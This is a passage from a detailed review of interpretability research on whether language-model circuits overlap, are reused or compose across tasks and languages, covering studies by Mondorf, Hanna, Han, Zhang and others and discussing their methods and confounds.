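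Labels from one task also miss heads. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) started from the labels in the IOI circuit, then scored all the heads of GPT-2 small for induction and for attention to the previous token. They extended both labels to high-scoring heads that had none. They also replaced one of the three duplicate-token heads with one that scored higher in their replication.

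Yamagiwa and colleagues' method compares heads without using any task. Each head reads from and writes to a limited set of directions in the residual stream, and the method measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. The overlap is the sum of cos²θ over the angles θ between the two sets of directions, so it is zero if they are perpendicular and equals the number of directions if they coincide. The method reproduced known links in the IOI circuit, such as those from an inhibition head to mover heads, more clearly than an earlier measure based on weights. It also singled out head 4.7, whose output overlaps strongly with the inputs of many later heads. Such a head could plausibly serve many tasks, but weights show only which connections are available, so the method can't be used to identify which ones a particular task uses.

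## String-editing operations and whether complex tasks are built from the circuits of simple ones

A model could reuse whole circuits as well as single heads, performing a complex task with the circuits for the simpler tasks that make it up. If so, researchers could study a small set of basic circuits and work out the rest by combining them. Mondorf and colleagues looked for such circuits in a model trained to edit strings of symbols, where the relation between any two tasks is known exactly.

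### Ten operations in one model

The model is an encoder-decoder with about 58 million parameters. The encoder reads the whole prompt, and the decoder writes the answer symbol by symbol, using the encoder's output through extra attention blocks called cross-attention. Each prompt names an operation and gives one or two strings.

| Operation | Input | Correct output | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
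| copy | A B C D | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A | 99.2% |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D | 84.8% |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B | 83.2% |
| remove first | A B, C D | C D | 97.5% |
| remove second | A B, C D | A B | 99.9% |

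Some operations contain others. Echo is copy with the last symbol written twice, and repeat is copy done twice. The training data also included nested prompts, which apply one operation to the result of another.

### Learning a circuit as a mask

Mondorf and colleagues searched for the whole circuit at once instead of scoring units one at a time. Their units are the individual numbers that each block adds to the residual stream, a much finer grain than heads and MLP blocks. The model has 30 blocks that each write 512 numbers, for a total of 15,360 units.

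Each unit i gets a dial mᵢ. At 1 the unit keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes its average value over prompts for the task, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the dials to minimise

loss = (mismatch between the circuit's predictions and the full model's) + λ · Σ mᵢ

The first term favours faithful circuits, and the second adds a penalty λ for every unit kept. Each dial is an S-shaped function of an adjustable number. The function gets steeper during training, which pushes the dials towards 0 or 1. The units whose dials end at 1 form the circuit.

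The researchers tested the method on four small transformers whose circuits they already knew, because a compiler called Tracr had produced the weights from hand-written programs. The method recovered the circuits for copy, reverse and swap neuron by neuron. The compiled echo program was right only 42 per cent of the time, and the method reproduced that behaviour too. In the trained model, five runs with different random seeds found the same circuit for prepend. However, ablating with zeros instead of averages led to substantially different circuits for several operations.

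### Circuit size and overlap

The penalty λ largely determines how big a circuit is. When Mondorf and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.000001, the copy circuit grew from 2 to 30 per cent of the units and its faithfulness rose from 0.23 to 0.999. The repeat circuit grew from 2 to 65 per cent.

At the settings they chose, the copy circuit is the smallest, with about 13 per cent of the units, and the prepend circuit is the largest, with 39 per cent. They suggest that more complex operations occupy more of the model. But they also set λ ten times lower for the four operations on two strings than for the six on one string, so part of the difference comes from this search setting. Lowering λ by the same factor enlarged the repeat circuit from 20 to 32 per cent. The two removal tasks had the same λ, so comparing them is fairer. The circuit for removing the first string is notably larger than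 the one for removing the second, perhaps because the model can remove the second string just by copying up to the comma and stopping.

Most pairs of circuits have an IoU of 0.20 to 0.30, whereas two random circuits each containing 20 per cent of the units would have an IoU of about 0.11. The true baseline is probably higher, because the one-string circuits are concentrated in the same parts of the model. In the decoder, they contain many cross-attention units but typically less than 10 per cent of the units in each MLP or self-attention block. All ten operations also move symbols from the input to the output, so the experiment has no unrelated task to show how much any two circuits in this model would overlap.

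The copy circuit is the best candidate for a building block because most of it is contained in the others. The repeat circuit copies strings with 90 per cent accuracy and the echo circuit with 83 per cent, but the copy circuit can perform neither repeat nor echo. We would expect this if the repeat and echo circuits consisted of the copy circuit plus something that controls when to stop, but it could also mean only that larger circuits can do more. The reverse circuit gets no copying prompts right, so the relation doesn't extend to every operation.

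### Similar answers and missing units

The copy circuit's faithfulness on swap drops from 0.64 to 0.01 when scoring counts only the symbols that differ between the two tasks' answers. Scoring the whole output inflates faithfulness most for the tasks that seem most likely to share a circuit, because their answers are the most alike.

The ablated units may also help to keep the copy circuit copying. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the circuit on swap prompts, they held every unit outside it at its average value from copy prompts, and those averages could indicate that the task was copying. The researchers caution that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it excludes as well as what it includes.

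Even when the whole answer must be correct, a circuit can get a prompt right by performing a different operation. Reverse, swap and shift all give the same answer for a string of two symbols, and reverse and swap also give the same answer for three. The swap circuit gets 27 per cent of reverse prompts right, and some of these may be short strings that it swaps. Yet the reverse circuit gets only 1 per cent of swap prompts right, although reversing would also solve the short ones. Scores for each string length would help to explain this difference.

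### Joining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues next combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every unit in either circuit. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each circuit and each union answered correctly.

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
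| swap, reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse, echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The result for echo is striking because neither original circuit can do the task alone. Echo isn't a composition of repeat and reverse, however, since applying both to A B C D gives D C B A D C B A in either order. The union may output the string once, as repeat would, then start to reverse it and stop after one symbol. Mondorf and colleagues suggest instead that the extra units shift the repeat circuit's activations towards a state from which the model can perform echo. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

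The losses count against the idea that circuits are self-contained modules. If the repeat circuit were a module, it should still work after units from the swap circuit are added, but its accuracy on repeat fell from 86 per cent to zero. The choice of averages may explain part of the loss. Units outside a union are set to their averages on the first circuit's task, and in the last two unions in the table, accuracy collapsed on the second circuit's task. The swap circuit still had 84 per cent accuracy on its own task after the union with repeat, and the reverse circuit still had 80 per cent after the union with echo. Repeating each test with the other task's averages would show how much of the loss comes from this choice.

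### Composition or added capacity

When circuits compose, one produces an intermediate result that another uses. The union of two circuits can also gain a skill without composition, simply because it contains more of the model. The full model performs the echo task almost perfectly, so a large enough set of its units will too, whether or not those units form two meaningful circuits.

A control for size would separate these explanations. Researchers could add the same number of units to the repeat circuit, taken from the same blocks but outside the reverse circuit. If accuracy on echo rose just as much, the gain would not be specific to the reverse circuit. They could also count how many units of echo's own circuit the union contains.

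Nested prompts would allow a more direct test. To answer "repeat swap A B C D", a model that works in steps must first represent D B C A and then repeat it. If the union of the swap and repeat circuits composes the two operations, it should solve such prompts. Patching in the intermediate result from another string should then make the model repeat that result instead.

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced this kind of hand-over in a transformer with only two encoder and two decoder layers. Each prompt assigns colours to symbols, such as A = red and D = pink, and defines a function through an example, such as "A S D = pink red". The model must apply the function to other symbols, and it did so with 98 per cent accuracy on combinations not in its training data.

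One group of heads marks each symbol's definition with the symbol's position in the question, and a second group passes that position on to the colour. Other heads use the example to work out which position each colour in the answer should come from. An output head then finds the colour marked with that position and writes it. When Tang and colleagues ablated the first group, the position information disappeared from the second group's output, which confirms that the second group depends on the first.

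This model combines functions without having a circuit for each one. The same heads carry out whatever function the prompt defines. Searching for separate "swap" and "repeat" circuits would turn up largely the same heads both times, so joining the two circuits would add little. A model can therefore solve composed tasks systematically without building them from the circuits of simpler tasks.

### Earlier tests in small networks

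*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) distinguished reuse from composition before circuits became a common unit of analysis. A network can compose two functions but learn a separate copy of each for every place it needs them. It can also use the same weights for two tasks without feeding the result of one into the other.

To test for reuse, they trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One adder would be enough, since both sums use the same operation on the same range of numbers. They then learned a mask for each sum to find the weights it needed, and removed those needed for the first. In a simple feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20 per cent on the first sum but was still 94 per cent on the second. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2 and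 100 per cent, so both networks had learned addition twice.

Sharing depended more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has to convert different inputs into the same form for the shared part, then send the results to different places. Their networks also had little need to conserve weights. In another experiment, a network trained on one image task after another shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones.

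The researchers also trained a recurrent network and a transformer to turn commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then learned masks that removed some of the weights, using a subset of commands that included every rule but not every combination. The remaining weights did much worse on the omitted combinations, although the full networks could handle them. Some weights were apparently specific to particular combinations, which would be unnecessary in a network that applied general rules.

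Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, objected that this experiment never looked for the individual steps, such as a general operation for "twice". They trained image and language networks to find the odd one out among four items, using rules with two conditions. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke one of these conditions. For each condition, they learned a mask that selected a subnetwork, then tested that subnetwork and the rest of the network separately.

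In many cases the subnetwork for "inside" did better on images that depended on it, while the rest of the network did better on images that depended on "touching". But a network that judged number and contact seemed to have a compact subnetwork only for contact, and its counting was spread out. In three cases, including counting, the pattern did not differ significantly from that of a randomly initialised network. Pretraining made the separation more reliable for language but not for images.

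These results are better evidence for separate parts than for a sequence of steps. The two conditions are joined only by "and", so neither check depends on the other's result and the network can do both in parallel. The results also don't contradict the addition experiment, because a network can divide a task into parts and still learn the same part twice.

### Circuits that researchers connect themselves

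A researcher should be able to take out a self-contained part and connect it to another. Shi, Ouyang and Qian did this in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), using a small network that calculates a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They extracted the weights that matter most to each calculation and fed the output of one subnetwork into another. The chain reconstructed a(a + b) without retraining. This is a more direct test than a union because one part has to use another's output.

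The separation depended on training the network with a penalty on the size of its weights, which drives unneeded weights to zero. This made the subnetworks smaller and more specialised. On a measure of how strongly each weight's influence concentrates on particular calculations, the deepest hidden layer scored 0.88 with the penalty and 0.28 without it. Ordinary language models aren't usually trained with such strong pressure towards sparsity, so their circuits may be harder to separate. The researchers also chose the connections themselves, so the experiment shows that the parts can be composed, but not that the network composes them when it calculates a(a + b).

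*CircuitTree*, by Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), takes the idea much further in HuBERT, a speech model. The researchers started with 39 circuits, each detecting a single English vowel or consonant, and merged them into two groups to identify whole syllables. They incorrectly write that Mondorf and colleagues experimented only on toy models generated with Tracr. Mondorf's group used those models only to validate the search method, and the unions come from the trained string-editing model.

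Simple unions of circuits also worked badly in HuBERT. Some circuits kept 2 to 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20 per cent, so a union tended to behave like the denser circuit. Weights that helped one circuit could also interfere with another. Wei and colleagues rescaled the masks to correct for density, then merged them one weight matrix at a time, accepting a merge only if no circuit's detection score fell by more than 0.02. The "tree" in the name records which circuits can share each matrix, so a failed merge with a new circuit doesn't undo earlier ones.

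The merged circuits identified 64.8 per cent of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0 per cent when all 39 ran separately. At least some of the circuits shared a mask in 99.5 per cent of the matrices, but all of them did in only 30.3 per cent. These figures measure how much sharing the circuits can tolerate after an algorithm has imposed it, not how much the original circuits overlapped.

The separate circuits recognise syllables slightly better than the merged ones, so this ability doesn't come from the merging. Another circuit decides whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and the system then puts the two predicted sounds into a template. *CircuitTree* is good evidence that many circuits can share weights with little loss, but the step that turns sounds into syllables happens outside the merged circuits.

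### Two-step arithmetic and two-step facts

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the union of two circuits with the circuit that a model actually uses for the composed task. It uses EAP-IG to find one circuit for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication and division, and one for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The next table gives the number of top-ranked connections that each pair of circuits shares.

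| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the two arithmetic circuits and the two-step circuit | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union matches the two-step circuit best, but the margin is modest. The two arithmetic circuits share 357 of their top 1,000 connections, so much of the match could come from connections that any arithmetic problem needs. The union also has the advantage of drawing its top connections from two circuits. A fairer test would compare the two-step circuit with each arithmetic circuit alone and with unions that include an unrelated task. Even without these controls, more than half of the two-step circuit's top 1,000 connections are missing from the union's top 1,000.

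The same study used the circuits to guide fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The researchers gave larger matrices to the five layers where a circuit's connections had changed most. Accuracy on two-step problems rose from 0.9 per cent before fine-tuning to 67.2 per cent when they chose the layers from the two-step circuit, 65.5 per cent when they chose them from the union, and 62.3 per cent when they chose five layers at random. The union is therefore a useful guide to which layers to train. But choosing layers from two quite different circuits can give the same five, so this result is weak evidence on whether the model combines the two arithmetic circuits.

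A model may solve a multi-step task without carrying out the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied questions where the answer to one lookup is needed for a second. Sometimes the intermediate answer appeared in the residual stream before the final one. In other cases the model produced the final answer with no detectable trace of the intermediate one. This direct route was dominant where a roughly constant shift in the space of word representations leads from the question's subject to the final answer. The circuit for answering such a question need not contain the circuits for its two steps. The models also sometimes failed to combine two facts that they could recall separately, so having both circuits doesn't guarantee that a model can connect them.

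## Grammar, reasoning and other kinds of competence

Most of the overlap described so far is between tasks that require similar steps, such as copying a name or finding the next item in a sequence. Circuits might also share components when their tasks use the same broad ability, such as language, mathematics or understanding other people. Many neuroscientists think that parts of the human brain specialise in such abilities, and a language model could develop a similar division during training.

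### Formal and functional competence

In 2024, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues divided linguistic ability into two kinds of competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, for example by making verbs agree with their subjects. Functional competence means using language to achieve something, which may involve reasoning, recalling facts, following a story or working out what someone believes. They based this division largely on brain scans, in which a set of regions called the language network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words, but shows no such response to mathematics, music or computer code. Murphy and Woolnough argue that this evidence relies too heavily on one scanning method, while Forkel and Hagoort question whether to separate formal from functional language use at all.

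Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might improve at functional tasks if they kept formal and functional competence as separate as the brain does. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether models already keep them separate. The three researchers had earlier compared overlap with faithfulness in GPT-2 small. This time they studied five models from different families, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

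| Kind | Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | Continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb |
| Formal | Pronoun agreement | Refer to Maria as "she" |
| Formal | Negative polarity | Prefer "never" where "ever" would be ungrammatical |
| Formal | Hypernymy | Name the category that roses belong to |
| Formal | Wug test | Form the plural of an invented word such as "trult" |
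| Functional | IOI | Name the person who receives something |
| Functional | Entity tracking | Name the object in one of several boxes |
| Functional | Colored Objects | Name the colour of one of several objects |
| Functional | Greater-Than | Complete a year with a later one |
| Functional | Country–Capital | Name the capital of a country |

They also included the reverse of the last task, which asks for the country.

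### Little overlap, even among formal tasks

Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections between components with EAP-IG and, for each task, took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average across the models, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71 per cent of the connections and the one for Colored Objects contains 3.00 per cent. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their IoU would be only about 0.24, so some of the low overlaps reflect only a difference in size.

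If models had a separate language network, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. The preprint's medians don't show this pattern.

| Tasks compared | Median IoU of connections | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

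Nearly all the overlaps are well above the level expected for random circuits under a hypergeometric test, but the difference between 0.15 and 0.11 is small. The clearest groups are much narrower than formal and functional competence. The two capital tasks have an IoU of 0.43, and IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking average 0.27 with one another. Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by their overlaps. Subject–verb agreement, negative polarity and the wug test formed a group, but Greater-Than joined it before the other formal tasks did. Hypernymy joined the group containing IOI.

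The functional tasks are also written in language, so their circuits might contain the formal ones. To test this, Hanna and colleagues measured how much of each circuit appeared in the others. Most other circuits contained much of the small circuits for subject–verb and pronoun agreement, but less of those for hypernymy and negative polarity. Two further tasks, symbolic arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens, involve no ordinary language. Their circuits still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, so the overlap between formal and functional circuits can't come only from processing sentences.

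Part of the overlap comes from the MLP blocks, all of which appear in every circuit. The connections shared by all the circuits mostly run from one MLP block to another, at every depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" and consider it the main source of overlap. When they excluded it, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Removing only the connections common to every circuit could not have halved the largest circuit, since the smallest is less than a quarter of its size. They may have excluded all connections to and from the shared blocks. Whichever connections they excluded, the remaining overlap is not due to the backbone.

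### Formal circuits on other formal tasks

Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits on one another's tasks. A circuit usually did better on tasks of its own kind. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed one group, the two capital tasks another, and the other functional tasks a third. The separation was stronger when the circuits consisted of whole components or of the individual numbers in the components' outputs, although circuit overlap at either level still did not group the formal tasks together.

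The scores are low in absolute terms. In subject–verb agreement, the corrupted prompt requires the opposite verb form. A circuit that gave both forms equal probability would therefore score about 0.5 if the model is equally confident on both prompts. A score of 0.11 means the model still largely gives the answer to the corrupted prompt. The typical formal circuit therefore can't perform another formal task, although it recovers slightly more of the right behaviour than a functional circuit.

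Circuits with little overlap could be partly interchangeable for at least two reasons. The few connections they share may have especially large effects, while IoU counts all connections equally. Alternatively, the model may have several ways to perform each formal task, so that different circuits can each be enough to perform it.

The second explanation became more prominent as the paper was revised. In the abstract of the earlier preprint, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle say only that formal tasks may share mechanisms. In the abstract published in *Computational Linguistics* (2026), they say the results suggest that formal tasks share a set of formal mechanisms, though not all of them are strictly necessary for every task. The accepted manuscript of August 2025 already has this wording. In its introduction, they propose that there is a broad pool of mechanisms, and that several circuits drawn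 from it could each solve the same task.

Both versions reject a single formal network, but they interpret the faithfulness results differently. A pool would explain the low overlap, but to show that a model has alternative routes, researchers would also need to remove one formal circuit and check whether another can replace it.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They object that "functional" competence lumps together abilities for which the human brain has separate networks. They instead compared four domains: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Despite its name, formal reasoning belongs to functional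 competence in Mahowald and colleagues' terms.

The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. Each of the 46 tasks consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues used only pairs for which the model got both answers right. They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token before the answer. For each task, they kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

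Averaged across task pairs and models, the IoU was 0.129 for two tasks from the same domain and 0.030 for two from different domains. Because the sets are equal in size, these values correspond to tasks sharing roughly 23 per cent of their top neurons within a domain and 6 per cent across domains.

Both figures are far above the IoU of 0.0005 expected for random sets, although the true baseline is higher because the top neurons of all four domains cluster in the middle and late layers. The domains are therefore distinct but share some top neurons, and even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different ones.

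Han and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the difference between 0.129 and 0.030 was an accident of how the tasks were grouped. They shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. A difference as large as the real one almost never occurred (p < 0.0001), either in the average matrix or in any single model.

They also clustered the tasks without using the labels. The resulting groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, they set the number of groups to four in advance, so the result doesn't show whether another number would fit better. The ranking of task pairs by overlap was similar across models. The average Kendall correlation between their matrices was 0.70, so if one pair of tasks overlaps more than another in one model,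 the same is true in a second model about 85 per cent of the time.

### Removing the neurons of another task

Han and colleagues tested the neurons' effects by selecting the top neurons for one task and altering them while the model performed another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative prompt, which has a different answer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, by the domain of the task the neurons came from.

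| Domain | Tasks | IoU within domain | IoU with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 20 | 0.142 | 0.031 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 0.127 | 0.047 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 0.086 | 0.030 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects mathematics, logic and code, which make up about two-thirds of those pairs. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

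The losses also depend on what replaces the original activations, because activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss on other language tasks fell from 19.6 points to 6.2 when Han and colleagues used average activations, and to 8.5 when they used zeros. On physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 points to 1.8 with averages and 3.7 with zeros. The losses were still larger within each domain than across domains.

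### Similar prompts and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap even if the reasoning had little in common. Han and colleagues therefore clustered the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a vector. The clustering that best matched the four domains had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for the neurons. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, although the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the other measures (0.38 to 0.47).

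When the analysis was repeated on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but few of the others, the neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This shows that the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern comes from reasoning, because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both prompts in a pair, which left little difference in behaviour to explain.

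These controls don't account for similar answers. The researchers scored neurons just before the answer, where neurons that favour a particular kind of word, such as numbers or emotions, are likely to rank highly. Some of the grouping could come from these neurons. The overlap between arithmetic and code doesn't rule this out, since several code tasks also have numbers as answers. A better test would compare tasks from different domains that have the same possible answers, such as "yes" and "no".

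Han and colleagues also argue that the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain. They assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* links skills, datasets and parts of a model in a network. It reports that models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and that their clusters partly resemble the more distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains.

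### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies report similar overlap among language tasks, with a median IoU of 0.15 in the first and an average of 0.099 in the second. They differ much more on the overlap between language tasks and other tasks, which is 0.11 in the first and 0.010 in the second.

The cut-off is the difference with the most evidence. When Han and colleagues kept more neurons for each task, the contrast between domains shrank.

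| Share of neurons kept | IoU within domains | IoU across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.128 | 0.024 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.030 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.141 | 0.102 | 1.4 |

The values at 5 per cent are close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the units and groups differ and larger sets overlap more by chance. But the comparison shows that the same models can look clearly modular or only slightly so, depending on the threshold researchers choose. Hanna and colleagues included enough connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, and they acknowledge that a different threshold could change their results. Han and colleagues didn't test whether their top neurons are enough to perform a task.

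The choice of units may matter as much. Hanna and colleagues treat an MLP block as a single component, so two tasks that use entirely different neurons in the same blocks can appear to share both the blocks and the connections between them. They repeated the analysis with what they call neurons, meaning the numbers that each component adds to the residual stream, whereas Han and colleagues count the neurons inside the MLP blocks. The repeated analysis also produced much larger circuits, closer in size to the component circuits, which contain about a quarter of the model, so it doesn't show what the top 0.1 per cent of neurons inside the blocks would look like on the same tasks.

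The choice of tasks is another possible reason, and neither study ran its method on the other's full set. Five of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues chose test agreement, and three of those five test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), which has two of the same authors, concludes that agreement is a meaningful category within language models. Some of the overlap among the language tasks may therefore reflect agreement rather than language in general. The five formal tasks in the other study are more varied. Splitting functional competence into several domains could explain why functional tasks overlap so little, but it can't explain the low overlap among formal ones.

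The two studies' results agree more closely in tests of what the units do. Formal circuits work better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and altering the neurons for one language task mainly harms performance on other language tasks. But these tests measure different things, and neither study applied both to the same units.

The models could also explain part of the disagreement. The smaller models got 55 to 79 per cent of IOI prompts right, and one got only 42 per cent right on entity tracking, whereas Han and colleagues excluded prompts that a model got wrong. If specialisation develops as models get more capable, it may be weaker in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison with GPT-2 small is consistent with this, but that model is far smaller and fails most of the reasoning tasks. Applying the neuron analysis to models of different sizes from one family, on tasks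 that all of them can do, would separate the effect of size from the effect of failing the task.

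## The same grammatical task in different languages

Translating a task is another way to control for its wording. An English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens but can require the same operation, so if a model uses the same components for both, shared vocabulary can't explain the overlap.

### Indirect objects in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, tested BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, on IOI in English and Chinese. The model ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in 100 per cent of English prompts and 95 per cent of Chinese prompts. They identified the active heads using information flow routes, a method that measures each head's contribution to the residual stream without a corrupted prompt. For each language, they recorded how often each head's contribution passed a threshold across 50 prompts.

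These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tense, so switching the task changed which heads were active more than switching the language did. But 0.48 is high for two tasks with so little in common. Many of the heads the two tasks shared were also active in Chinese IOI, and BLOOM may use them for almost any prompt.

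Zhang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit in each language, then classified its heads with the tests that Wang and colleagues had devised for GPT-2. Most of the heads appeared in both circuits with the same roles.

They then compared two models with the same architecture, each trained on only one language: GPT-2 small and a Chinese model, CPM-distilled. They matched heads by role, because heads with the same layer and number can have different functions in separately trained models. Both models had duplicate-token, induction, inhibition and mover heads that carried out the same steps. GPT-2 also had negative mover heads, while the Chinese model instead had a copy-suppression head that gets its information directly from the duplicate-token heads. This difference may be smaller than it appears from the names, because McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2's negative mover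 heads also suppress copying.

Finding components with matching roles in separate models can't show that one model reuses its components. But if training on either language alone is enough to produce this procedure, BLOOM could have learned it twice, as the small networks of Csordás and colleagues did with addition, yet it seems to have learned it only once.

IOI is an easy test of sharing between languages because detecting a repeated name and copying the other one requires little knowledge of either language's grammar.

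### Verbs that change in English but not in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues' second task does depend on grammar. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the model should produce "walked". Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so in the translated prompt the model only has to repeat the verb. The researchers used Qwen2-0.5B, which is better at Chinese, and ablated three groups of components by setting their outputs to zero.

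| Components ablated | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 19.4 and 19.5 | The past-tense form keeps roughly the same rank, and the present-tense form rises 83 places | The correct verb rises about 5 places |
| Heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 | The past-tense form falls 142 places and the present-tense form 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 | The correct form is the top prediction in 18% of prompts, down from 58% | The correct verb is the top prediction in 24% of prompts, down from 25% |

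The heads in layer 21 work in both English and Chinese. They promote the verb from the prompt in all its forms, along with words that are similar in spelling or meaning. The two heads in layer 19 promote past-tense words in general, and in English they suppress the present-tense form. They also promote Chinese verbs followed by "了", which marks a completed action, but head 19.4 is rarely active on the Chinese prompts.

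The late MLP blocks seem to matter only for the English ending. Without them, the model often still ranked forms of the right verb highly, but it ranked the past-tense form above the present-tense one in only 47 per cent of prompts, down from 97 per cent.

This experiment changes both the language and the operation, because the Chinese task only requires copying the verb. The components may therefore be specific to inflection rather than to English. An English prompt with no change of tense, such as "Now I walk. Today I also", would test whether the MLP blocks are equally unimportant in English when the verb stays the same.

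### Singular and plural in English and Spanish

English and Spanish both change the verb to match the number of the subject. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced this agreement in Gemma 2B, a Google model. They used activation patching on pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and the other with a plural subject.

In English, head 13.7 had the largest effect of any head at the last position. Head 17.4 also helped, while head 17.7 worked against the right answer. All three heads had effects in the same direction in Spanish. The MLP blocks after head 13.7 turned its output into a preference for one verb form.

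The researchers looked for the direction along which the head's output varies most, to find out what it passes on. In both languages, this direction separated singular subjects from plural ones. Neuron 2069 in layer 13 responds to this signal. Its activation is positive for plural subjects, which promotes words such as "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, which promotes "is" and "has". Negative activation also promotes a few foreign plural forms, including the Spanish "continúan", so the neuron's effect is not the same in all languages.

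The decisive test used the direction calculated from English sentences alone:

new output = old output ± α · d

Adding the English direction d, scaled by α, to the output of head 13.7 on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model predict plural verbs. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made the model predict singular verbs. The top predictions otherwise stayed mostly the same. Later components therefore use the signal in the same way in both languages, which counting shared heads couldn't show.

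Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a corresponding head in both Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects. They caution that the result may not hold for other model families or for languages less alike than English and Spanish.

### Agreement in more distant languages

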